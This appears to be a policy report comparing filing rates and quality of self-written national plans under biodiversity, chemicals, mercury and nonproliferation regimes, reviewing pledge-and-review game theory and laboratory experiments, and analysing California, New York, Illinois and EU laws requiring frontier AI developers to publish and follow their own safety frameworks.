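The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 6. General Measures for Conservation and Sustainable Use* requires each party to develop or adapt a national strategy "in accordance with its particular conditions and capabilities", which leaves the level of effort largely to the state. The article sets no deadline. The deadline came from the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a set of 23 global targets for 2030 that the parties adopted as a conference decision in 2022. They asked one another for revised plans before their summit in October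 2024. The duty to have a plan is binding, but the deadline for revising it has a weaker legal basis than the Paris deadline for pledges.

About 85 per cent of countries missed the biodiversity deadline, slightly fewer than missed the Paris deadline four months later. Carbon Brief's *Just 28% of countries have released nature pledges* (2025) counted plans from 55 of the 196 parties a year after the deadline. According to Asianet Newsable's *COP17 Begins Amid Gaps In National Biodiversity Plans*, the number had risen to 113 shortly before the next summit, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. More than half of the plans therefore arrived in the year before that summit. Peru, South Africa and Russia were among the countries that still had none.

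The Straits Times' *World faces nature reality check at UN biodiversity conference* gives a higher count of 144 action plans, which it attributes to the UN. That count probably covers more than the revised plans. According to Down To Earth's *CBD COP17*, the UN's own report for the summit found that nearly 60 per cent of parties had plans, which agrees with the lower count.

Governments that could not finish a plan could instead file a list of national targets, which sets out objectives but not how the state will reach them. By October 2026, 175 parties had filed targets. The parties also had to submit national reports on their progress by 28 February 2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026) notes that only four had come in when a preparatory meeting closed on 19 February. By the deadline there were 98, according to Carbon Brief's *Half of nations meet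 UN deadline for nature loss reporting* (2026), so the fixed date evidently led some governments to submit.

The plans were often weak. Global Issues' *As Biodiversity Loss Grows, Rome Talks Urge Nations to Step Up Action* (2026) reports that the convention's secretariat analysed 51 plans and 130 sets of targets and found that many fell short of the change required. The framework's best-known target is to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030. Of 137 countries that had filed plans or targets, 70 did not commit to protecting 30 per cent within their own borders, according to Eco-Business' *Revealed* (2025). Because the 30 per cent target is global, however, a small, crowded country could reasonably promise less if others promised more.

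But the other countries have not pledged enough to make up the difference. The Straits Times' *World leaders urged to ‘course correct’ as UN nature goals fall short* reports that national pledges would together protect 27 per cent of land and 12 per cent of the ocean. The ocean figure also reflects a general limit of national plans, since national waters make up only about two-fifths of the ocean. Governments could protect 30 per cent of those waters and still cover only about 12 per cent of the ocean.

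There is little sign so far that the plans have changed much in practice. The share of land under protection has grown by two percentage points since 2020, to about 19 per cent, according to UA.News' *UN report*. By the parties' own assessments, fewer than half of their national targets are on track, and the world is on course to meet one of the 23 global targets. The French policy institute IDDRI cautions that there is still little information on whether particular policies work. The UN had received only 89 plans when it stopped collecting data for its report, so about two dozen governments filed too late to inform the collective review.

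The Yerevan summit adopted a list of priorities up to 2030, which WAM's *COP17* (2026) calls a roadmap. The priorities include stronger monitoring and reporting. Like the Paris stocktake, the review looked at all the parties together.

### Chemicals and mercury

The Stockholm Convention itself binds parties to prohibit or restrict the production, use and trade of listed chemicals, and any exemption a state registers generally expires after five years (Ohno 2026, presentation). Each party must also file its first national implementation plan within two years of joining and update it periodically (Stockholm Convention, *National Implementation Plans*).

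Governments usually update their plans when the parties add chemicals to the convention's list, because each government then has to work out where those chemicals occur in its country and how to deal with them. The convention's public list of plans groups them by the round of additions they address. It gives no totals, so it provides no filing rate to compare with the others. The 2025 conference urged parties without a current plan to send one "as soon as possible", so some were behind that year. The Stockholm Convention's *Call for information in follow-up to twelfth meeting* gives no deadline for sending the plans.

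Governments also use the plans for other work. At a 2025 workshop on treaty reporting, a speaker estimated that updating its plan gives a state about 90 per cent of the data it needs for its regular report (GGKP (2025), an account by a green growth knowledge platform). If that is right, a state that neglects its plan also makes its report harder to write.

The core of the treaty binds every party, but parties have some choice over new listings. Seventeen parties, including China, India and Russia, have reserved the right to accept new listings one at a time, and no new listing binds them until they accept it. This group includes some of the largest chemical producers. Other parties can refuse a new listing by giving notice, as the European Union and Japan have both done for particular chemicals, though they later reversed those refusals.

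Minamata combines bans with self-written plans in a different way. The treaty phases out products that contain mercury, such as fluorescent lamps, thermometers and some cosmetics, and limits its use in industry (EnviroNews Nigeria, *Minamata Convention marks eight years of global progress to make mercury history*, 2025). In November 2025 the parties set 2034 as the date for ending the use of mercury in dental fillings, according to posts by the Minamata Convention (2025). But small-scale gold mining, the largest source of mercury emissions, remains legal. The campaign network IPEN wants the parties to stop permitting mercury use in this mining by 2032 (*Quick Views on the Minamata Convention on Mercury*, 2025).

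Miners mix mercury into crushed ore, where it binds to the gold, and then burn it off. A party that decides this kind of mining is "more than insignificant" in its territory must notify the secretariat and write a plan with the contents listed in Annex C. These include an estimate of current mercury use, steps to bring miners under regulation, a public health strategy and a timetable. The state chooses its own reduction target, but its plan must include action to eliminate four practices, including burning mercury-laden gold in residential areas. These minimum contents are stricter than the Paris list of headings because they settle some of what the government must try to do.

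According to the Minamata Convention's *Matters for consideration by the Conference of the Parties* (2025), 51 parties had given notice by the end of May 2025 and 35 had filed plans. Judging by the dates of their notices, five of the other 16 had until August 2026 or later, and Liberia's plan was due in June 2025 at the earliest. The remaining ten were overdue, including Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. Peru and Honduras gave notice in May 2015, two years before the treaty took effect, and had filed nothing a decade later.

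Parties have done much worse with the three-yearly progress reviews. When the secretariat asked for them in the first full round of reports, four parties answered, but none attached a review. Two sent their original plans and one sent a study done for its plan. The four included Peru, which had no plan on file. No party submitted a review in the following round. The secretariat found that many plans described how the government would track progress but lacked procedures for the review that the treaty requires.

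In November 2025 the parties adopted a template for the reviews. They can use it in their next reports, due on 31 December 2027, according to the Minamata Convention's *Intersessional work*.

Without reviews, it is difficult to say whether the plans have reduced mercury use. PlanetGOLD, an international programme that helps small-scale miners, had prevented 33.8 tonnes of mercury emissions by June 2024, but some of its projects might have gone ahead without a national plan. The first evaluation of the treaty's effectiveness is still to come. According to a presentation by APMMN (2025), a mercury monitoring network, parties asked for help establishing baseline data for that evaluation, so even the baseline is uncertain in some places.

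Smuggling is a further difficulty, because a government with a careful plan for its miners may still be unable to stop mercury from coming over the border. Of the 51 parties that commented on obstacles in their latest reports, 14 described problems with the mercury trade that may be linked to gold mining.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council can bind every UN member without asking for its consent, and it did so in *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. The resolution decides that all states "shall" refrain from supporting non-state actors who seek weapons of mass destruction, and "shall" adopt and enforce laws and domestic controls against them. It only calls upon states, however, to report within six months on what they have done or intend to do. A later resolution, in 2011, encouraged them to write national action plans voluntarily.

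Resolution 1540 reverses the Paris Agreement's split between binding procedure and self-chosen content. A state breaches the resolution if it has no controls on dangerous materials, but not if it lacks an action plan. The contrast is a little less sharp in practice, because the resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws adopted under each state's own procedures, and governments still decide much of what those laws contain.

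Despite the soft wording, nearly all states have reported, although it took a long time. Olberg's *Implementing Resolution 1540* (2006) suggests that only about 50 states reported around the October 2004 deadline. The Council's committee counted 179 by the end of 2017 and 182 a year later (1540 Committee (2018)). The total has since reached 185 of 193. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) still lists eight states without a first report, the same number as in March 2023.

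Much of the late progress came from working with states individually. In 2017 the committee's chair wrote to the 16 states that had not yet filed a report and met the delegation of Equatorial Guinea, which filed that year (1540 Committee (2018)). The committee's experts travelled to Timor-Leste to help draft a report, and the government submitted one in 2018. The Paris compliance committee had no money for such visits.

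Optional plans are much less common. The committee had received eight by 2013 (1540 Committee (2013)) and 48, from 39 states, by November 2025. Four expert visits in 2025 helped governments prepare or revise their plans.

The reports vary widely in quality. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UNSCR 1540 Resource Collection*, states with established export controls often described them at length, while others, particularly developing economies, did little more than express support for the resolution. The 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* prescribe no template. The committee's experts sort the information from each state into a standard table, called a matrix, and add official government material from other sources. The committee's *1540 Matrices* describes these tables as a way to arrange technical help and continue a dialogue with governments.

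The committee's chair says a comprehensive review in 2022 found significant progress in carrying out the resolution, though full implementation remains a long-term task. This is the committee's account of its own field, and it can't separate the effect of reporting from the effects of the binding duty to legislate and the assistance other states offered.

### Which features go with better plans

There are several measures of whether states file, but only scattered evidence of whether what they file is any good.

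| Document | Legal status | Filed |
|---|---|---|
| Revised biodiversity plans | Plan compulsory, revision requested | 113 of 196 (58%) |
| Biodiversity targets | Accepted when a full plan is not ready | 175 of 196 (89%) |
| Biodiversity progress reports | Compulsory | 73% |
| Minamata gold-mining plans, with outside funding | Compulsory for treaty parties | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Minamata initial assessments, with outside funding | Optional | 86 of 120 (72%) |
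| Minamata general implementation plans | Optional | 4 |
| First reports under Resolution 1540 | "Calls upon" | 185 of 193 (96%) |
| Action plans under Resolution 1540 | Optional | 39 of 193 (20%) |

The verb alone predicts very little. The highest rate in the table is for a report that the Security Council only called for, although states have had 21 years to write it and the Council's authority may have made the call sound like an order. At a Council meeting in December 2004, a speaker already told states that they "have to" report.

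Funding seems to matter more. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, pays developing countries to prepare several of these documents. As of June 2025, countries had filed 37 of the 50 gold-mining plans that the fund supported, according to the Minamata Convention secretariat. The total number of plans on file was also 37 (35 from parties and two from states that had not joined the convention), so apparently no country had filed one without the fund's support.

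The same fund paid for initial assessments, which are general studies of a country's mercury problem that the treaty allows but does not require. Countries filed them at almost the same rate as the compulsory plans. A state that accepts a grant to write a document usually has to produce it, so a grant may be as effective as a treaty duty in getting the document written. The general implementation plans are also optional, but the secretariat's figures list no grants for them, and only four parties have filed one.

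Funding may also explain some of the delay over biodiversity. Many developing countries said their plans were late because the money arrived late, and more than twenty African states filed theirs in the year before the Yerevan summit. But carrying out plans costs more than writing them. Rich countries gave about 16 billion dollars a year for nature protection between 2023 and 2025, against a promised 20 billion, according to UA.News, which cites figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

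It is harder to tell whether templates help. Resolution 1540 has none and its reports are uneven, but the thinnest came from states that had few controls to describe, which a template would not have changed. The Stockholm Convention is moving to a common electronic template, as GGKP's *NIP Harmonized Template and Online Submission* (2025) explains. Minamata's new template for progress reviews will be a better test. Almost nobody wrote these reviews before it existed, so a clear rise in the 2027 reports would suggest that it helps. However, parties can now also get grants to write the reviews, which could explain the rise.

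Deadlines for national plans work best when someone is about to use the plans. The largest group of biodiversity plans came in as a global review approached, and the latest Paris pledges clustered around a climate conference. Deadlines for Minamata plans differ by country and are not tied to any event, and little happened when Peru's passed years ago.

States also tend to submit reports more reliably than plans. Half of the biodiversity parties filed their progress reports on time, while about 15 per cent filed their plans on time. The Paris parties showed the same pattern, probably because a report needs no new promise from the cabinet. The same reason could explain much of the difference between Resolution 1540's reports and its action plans, whatever their legal status.

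Designers of an AI treaty would probably be most interested in linking plans to a binding rule, but there is little evidence that this helps. The Stockholm bans give each plan a definite purpose and a reason to update it, which the biodiversity convention does not. But there is no comparison of the quality of the two sets of plans, and even their filing rates can't be compared because of the missing total. Minamata's bans don't provide evidence either, because they apply to lamps and thermometers, while its plans apply to gold mines. The parties probably chose plans for gold mining because it was hard to ban, so any difference in results between the two parts of the treaty may come from the difficulty of the problem rather than the legal instrument.

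Money and capacity complicate every comparison here. States with outside funding are poorer, states with thorough reports already had strong institutions, and states that give notice under Minamata by definition have a serious mercury problem. One way to control for this is to compare how the same government acts under several regimes. Senegal and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were two of the three states that the Paris committee named in 2026 for filing no new pledge and answering no letters. Yet both filed new biodiversity plans in the year before the Yerevan summit. Senegal filed its gold-mining plan in December 2019, eight months before any party's plan could fall due, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo filed one in 2020 without having joined the Minamata treaty.

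Both countries must be able to write a national plan, but different ministries may handle the different treaties, and a grant or an outside adviser may have been available for one document and not for another. The same comparison across every state, with a record of who paid for each plan, would be better evidence of the effect of legal duties than the totals are.

Funding may matter less for AI policies than for these plans, because the governments that host the leading developers can easily pay for a policy document. A fund to help states write national frontier-AI policies would mostly bring in countries that do not build frontier systems. It would raise the filing rate without necessarily getting policies from the states where they matter most.

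## What game theory and laboratory experiments predict

In a model or laboratory game, a researcher can change one rule and keep everything else the same. Researchers can't do this with filing records, so they can't separate the effect of a legal duty from that of a grant or an approaching summit.

### Why legal force might change behaviour

Lawyers usually call a rule "hard" law when it is binding, precise and open to interpretation by a court or similar body, and "soft" law when it is weaker in any of these respects. Bodansky treats these three properties as separate. Citing Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), he argues that legal force can make an agreement more effective even without courts or penalties.

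One reason is that ratifying a treaty sends a signal, a point Bodansky credits to Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005). A treaty usually needs the legislature's approval, so ratifying one shows wider support at home than accepting a political accord, which the executive can do alone. In a hybrid design, however, the legislature approves the duty to file a pledge, and the executive usually writes the pledge later. The signal therefore reveals little about the pledge.

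Bodansky also lists the effects on officials, reputation and domestic campaigners that the European Union hoped for at Paris. Precision can constrain a government too, because a breach of a precise rule is easier to see. The 1975 Helsinki Declaration was explicitly not legally binding, but he counts it among the most successful human rights instruments because its regular review conferences drew attention to the Soviet bloc's record.

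He weighs these gains against the trade-off between legal form and substance that American negotiators warned of at Paris. *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (Carnegie Council, 2015), an excerpt from his work, adds that legal force could raise ambition if it makes states more confident that others will do their share. His best evidence that states take legal commitments seriously is that they negotiate them more carefully, which would be irrational if legal force made no difference. This is good evidence of what governments believe, but the same caution could lead them to pledge less.

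### A game with two kinds of pressure

Suppose five players hold 20 tokens each. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. A token contributed to a common pool returns 0.4 to every player, including the giver, so the giver loses 0.6 but the group receives 2. Each player ends with 20 if everyone keeps their tokens and 40 if everyone contributes all of them. If one player keeps everything while the other four contribute everything, that player gets 52 and the others get 32. A self-interested player does better by keeping every token, whatever the others do.

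Now let each player first announce a pledge. A player loses r for every token by which the pledge falls short of 20, and p for every pledged token not delivered. These costs could be fines, criticism or lost trust. For each token, the player can leave it out of the pledge and lose r, pledge and deliver it and lose 0.6, or pledge it and default and lose p. A self-interested player chooses the cheapest option, so they deliver only if both r and p are at least 0.6. (At exactly 0.6 they are indifferent, and the example assumes they deliver.)

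| Pressure | r | p | Tokens pledged | Tokens delivered | Each player's final earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Any number | 0 | 20 |
| Mainly on broken pledges | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Mainly on low pledges | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Moderate on both | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Strong on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In the second row, every player complies fully but contributes nothing. In the fourth, the players end up worse off than with no pressure, because they pay the costs and still don't contribute.

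A binding duty to file separately lowers the payoff for submitting no pledge. A player can avoid that loss by filing a pledge of zero, so the duty leads players to file pledges but doesn't change r or p. It can affect contributions only indirectly, if publishing pledges exposes low ones to criticism or reporting reveals broken ones.

The Paris rules discourage broken pledges more than low ones, since parties must report whether they met their targets but no review body may judge the targets themselves. The example therefore predicts pledges that governments can easily keep, and several recent climate targets require little beyond existing policies. A legal duty to achieve the pledge would raise p further without changing r, which is roughly why American negotiators opposed one. The treaty's main pressure on r is the rule in Article 4.3 on progression and highest possible ambition, which no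 institution enforces.

The figure of 0.6 would also differ between states and sectors. A government gives up little by cutting emissions where clean energy has become cheap, so it needs little pressure to do so. The same treaty could then appear to work for electricity and fail for cement.

### Grades, fines and reputation in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested what happens when players judge each other. They put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each player had five chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen worth 1 euro each, and every chip contributed returned 5 cents to each player. The group also faced a "catastrophe" that would cost each player 20 euros. The catastrophe was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, and its probability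 then fell steadily to zero at 100. Once the group had contributed 50 chips, giving another 1-euro chip cost a player about 55 cents after subtracting the 5-cent return and the value of the lower risk to that player, so the incentive was close to the one in the token game.

The players chose a group target, made individual pledges and then contributed in two rounds. In three of the four versions, they also graded each other on the German school scale from 1 to 6, after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end, depending on the version. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

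In every version, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading after the pledges seems to have raised the pledges slightly but had no significant effect on contributions, much as in the third row of the table. Grading at the end had the largest effect, with contributions 19 per cent higher than without grading and an average risk of catastrophe of 62 per cent instead of 84. But the P value was 0.112, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine if grading had no effect. With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

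In the version where students graded each other between the rounds, a player's contribution affected their grade but their pledge did not. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more received worse grades. Players punished broken pledges once they could see each other's actions.

Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, found a result close to the one in the second row. They recruited 371 people through the National University of Singapore to play online in groups of three for 18 rounds. In each round, players chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. Producing more earned a player more but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out a player's earnings for the round. The group would do best if each player produced 19.2 units, but self-interested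 players would each produce 25.8.

After three ordinary rounds, some groups began to make pledges. Players proposed their own production limits, the group voted on them, and each player then decided whether to join the agreement. In some versions, players who joined paid a fine for each unit they produced above their pledge. In some, players could award each other reputation points, and the researchers had a tree planted in the winner's name.

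| Version | Average production | Joined the agreement | Pledges below the player's earlier production | Pledges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Reputation points only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and points | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines and points | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

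None of the differences in production was statistically significant. The average pledge was between 25 and 27 units, more than players were producing, so most could keep their pledges without changing anything. Almost nothing in the game penalized weak pledges. Fines improved compliance, but players could avoid them by pledging loosely or staying out. Players who produced less earned more reputation points, but players who made more ambitious pledges did not.

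In most of the earlier experiments that Del Ponte and colleagues review, promises without penalties did little to raise contributions. In one of the reviewed experiments, by Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021), players who negotiated a single commitment for everyone contributed more than players who each chose their own.

### A more favourable model, and a test of it

*Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) models Kyoto and Paris as two ways of bargaining. In the model, self-set pledges can do better than negotiated targets. Countries cut emissions and invest in clean technology. A tonne cut anywhere benefits every country equally, and each further tonne costs more to cut than the last. Countries differ only in their energy needs and starting technology. Under Kyoto-style bargaining, each country makes its cut conditional on the others' cuts, and the outcome gives full weight to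 everyone's interests. Under pledge and review, each country gives other countries' interests a smaller weight, w, between 0 and 1.

In the model, a country gives weight to others only because every party must approve the whole set of pledges. In Harstad's (2023) companion paper, *Pledge-and-review bargaining*, the parties are unsure how much delay the others will tolerate. A country can reduce the risk that someone rejects the package by pledging a little more than it would like, and more uncertainty raises w, the weight it gives to others.

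With a fixed set of members, pledge and review leads to smaller cuts, less investment and lower welfare. The result reverses when countries can choose whether to join, because an undemanding agreement attracts more members. The largest stable membership is 1 + 2/w, rounded down, which is three countries when w = 1 and 21 when w = 0.1. Each member's pledge is proportional to w(n − 1), where n is the number of members. This product is 2 in both cases, so each member pledges the same amount and the total is seven times larger with 21 members. The exact equality depends on Harstad's equations, but he shows that membership still grows as w falls when the cost function has a different shape.

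The advantage shrinks if few countries are left to attract, or if many would join a strict agreement anyway. Harstad sets w at about 1/97 to match the Paris Agreement's 195 members, so that membership can't count as evidence for the model. With this value, he calculates that the countries certain to take part would prefer pledge and review if there were 28 or fewer of them. In a 2018 summary, also called *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, he suggests that linking climate policy to trade could let a group adopt more demanding bargaining without losing too many members.

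Harstad also predicts that countries are more likely to keep non-binding pledges when they make them this way, because they are less tempted to default on undemanding pledges. Countries keep their pledges in the model because everyone returns to business as usual if one defaults. That is hard to reconcile with the American exits, after which other governments did not abandon their pledges. Harstad also assumes that every member pledges, so the model has no duty to file.

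Lippert and Tremewan (2021) tested a simplified version of Harstad's game in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*. At the University of Auckland, 310 people played in pairs for 20 rounds, with a new partner each round. Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed returned 0.75 units to each player. In one version, players contributed without pledging first. In the other three, they began with pledges, which took effect only if both players approved. Otherwise, each received a fallback payment.

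Players earned about 10 per cent more in all three versions with approval than without it. With a fixed fallback, they contributed 5.5 units on average, compared with 2.6 without approval, and their contributions did not decline over the 20 rounds. Harstad's theory predicts that approval helps mainly when the fallback is uncertain, with pledges of 12 units under uncertainty and at most 2 with a fixed fallback. Players instead pledged 6.2 units on average under uncertainty and 7.6 with a fixed fallback.

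Lippert and Tremewan suggest that approval lets cooperative people test a partner without risk. A generous player also loses little by rejecting a stingy partner. If one player pledges 12 and the other 6, a rejection loses the generous player 1.5 and the other 7.5. The veto penalized low pledges, and players could not default because approved pledges took effect automatically. This matches the last row of the token game, where there is strong pressure against both low pledges and broken ones.

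The Paris Agreement has neither feature. A state can look at the other pledges before it ratifies and decide to stay out, which is how Harstad justifies the approval stage. Staying out was a realistic option in 2015, but a state already in the treaty can't reject another's new pledge. The Auckland results are therefore better evidence for a veto than for the Agreement's review process.

### What students can and cannot show about states

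Laboratory games are useful for finding loopholes. If students learn within a few rounds to avoid a fine by making loose pledges, a finance ministry will probably learn to do the same. The games can also show the direction in which a rule changes behaviour.

These experiments can't show how large the effect would be among governments. The Singapore players were anonymous and earned about 11 Singapore dollars for half an hour, while a government's reputation affects its other negotiations for years. But Barrett and Dannenberg point out that free-riding usually gets worse in larger groups, though group size may matter less for frontier AI, where only a few countries count. Del Ponte and colleagues conclude that mechanisms that fail in the laboratory are unlikely to do better in practice, which seems too strong because they also say that a country's image faces far more intense scrutiny than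 a player's.

The games also leave out most of the ways in which law is supposed to work. The players have no legislature to persuade, no officials who follow routines and no campaigners who might sue them. A fine in a game can represent the penalty for a breach but not an official's sense of legal obligation. The failure of fines in Singapore is therefore weak evidence against Bodansky's argument about domestic politics.

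None of these three experiments varies whether pledging is compulsory. Everyone pledged in the Magdeburg game and in the Auckland versions with approval. In the Singapore versions with pledges, every player proposed a limit, and joining was always optional. The nearest comparison in their review is a 2013 experiment by Todd Cherry and David McEvoy, in which an agreement took effect only if everyone joined and players who broke it lost a deposit. Contributions rose, but the design combined full participation with a strong penalty, so it can't show what a duty to pledge does by itself.

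A direct test would be easy to run with the Singapore game. Some groups would have to submit a production limit and others could choose whether to, with any number up to the maximum of 40 accepted. Based on the token example, we would expect more pledges from the groups required to submit one, but the same production in both sets. If production were lower where pledging was compulsory, that would suggest that having to name a limit changes behaviour even when nobody punishes a weak one.

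## Laws that make AI developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework or risk a fine. The laws leave most of the framework's content to the developer, which creates incentives similar to those in the token game, where self-interested players pledged nothing when the penalty was high for breaking a pledge and low for making a weak one. The European Union has a related arrangement that prescribes more of the content. These laws are the closest existing test of the hybrid design in AI, though they apply to companies and a treaty would apply to governments.

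### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. No law required any of this. One public tracker found that by the deadline six companies had fully complied, four had partly complied and six had not complied.

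The companies' deadline for publishing their frameworks fell in the same week as the one for new climate pledges, which fewer than a tenth of the Paris parties met. The companies did better with a voluntary promise than states did with a binding duty, but all sixteen had volunteered, a few already had frameworks when they signed, and a company needs only its management's approval to publish, while a government would have to take its text through a cabinet. The comparison mainly shows that willing companies will publish without a legal duty. A law would make the most difference to the companies that published little or nothing.

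California's legislators gave much the same reason for acting. They found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some of them did not report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

California's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A State Assembly analysis of the law that followed quotes a dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio: early safety rules based on limited evidence might prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. If developers write the frameworks, legislators can act early without deciding what good safety practice is.

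New York similarly retreated within a single act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole text and dropped the prohibition.

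New York therefore dropped a rule about developers' conduct and kept rules about their documents, much as climate negotiators did between Kyoto and Paris. It did this even though it can fine companies, a power that no treaty body has over states.

### What it means to comply with one's own framework

California's SB 53 dates from September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, has an unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous year.

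Few companies meet both tests. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm's note, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These state laws apply to any developer with users in the state, wherever it has its headquarters.

The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

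The developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of models against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company could presumably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it uses none. In this respect the list of topics closely resembles the Paris Rulebook's list of headings.

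California's law goes further than the Paris Agreement by requiring developers to carry out their own plans. A large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the penalty clause lists failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" as a separate violation. Under the Paris Agreement, a state must pursue domestic measures aimed at its pledge, but it does not have to fulfil the pledge. At Paris, the European Union asked for a duty to implement pledges, which would have been weaker than the duty California now imposes on companies, but the United States refused.

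The duty to comply also seems to be an obligation of result. The act excuses a false statement about safety if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such excuse for departing from the framework. However, the act defines a framework as a set of "protocols", so a developer must carry out the tests, reviews and safeguards it has described but does not have to guarantee that its models cause no harm.

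Suppose a developer's safety framework says that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before release. If the developer then releases a model without the test, it has broken the law and may owe up to a million dollars, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If the framework had said instead that the developer "may involve outside experts where appropriate", it could release the same model without a test and comply. The developer could also replace the firm sentence with the vague one the day before the release. The act requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so the public might not learn of the new wording until weeks after the model came out.

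The act makes a precise sentence riskier than a vague one and does not set a minimum strictness for either, so company lawyers will tend to strike out firm promises. It also has no rule of progression, so a framework may get weaker every year as long as the developer explains why.

The fine is probably too small to change this calculation much, since a million dollars is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A public lawsuit, which only the Attorney General can bring, would probably hurt a company more.

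SB 53 does better on reporting. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Deadlines for national climate plans worked best when they coincided with an event that mattered to governments, and few events matter more to a developer than a release. For the risks of models used inside the company, however, the developer sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies, so California also lets developers set part of the procedure themselves.

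### The four arrangements side by side

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended text of New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the text of the Illinois law, also known as SB 315. The EU's AI Act places duties on all providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties.

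| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act with the code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must file | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and 500 million dollars in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk" that sign the code |
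| Minimum contents | Ten topics | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten as California | Risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards for each tier, forecasts; must be "state-of-the-art" |
| Must the developer follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it remains a signatory |
| Changing the text | Yearly review; publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Assessment at least yearly; dated changelog with reasons |
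| Who checks | Nobody reviews frameworks routinely; the Attorney General can sue | A new state office that can add reporting rules; the Attorney General can sue | A private auditor every year; the Attorney General can sue | The EU's AI Office |
| Highest penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million, then 3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 per cent of world turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

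New York's act adds the words "in detail", which may matter. All three states penalise a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and in New York a vague framework is arguably not compliant. The Irish Supreme Court quashed a national climate plan on similar grounds, because the statute required the plan to be specific. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules to implement the act, while California's act gives no one that power for safety frameworks. The New York office can add reporting requirements and require developers to submit their frameworks. A developer must also file a statement of its ownership and contacts with the office before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

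### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

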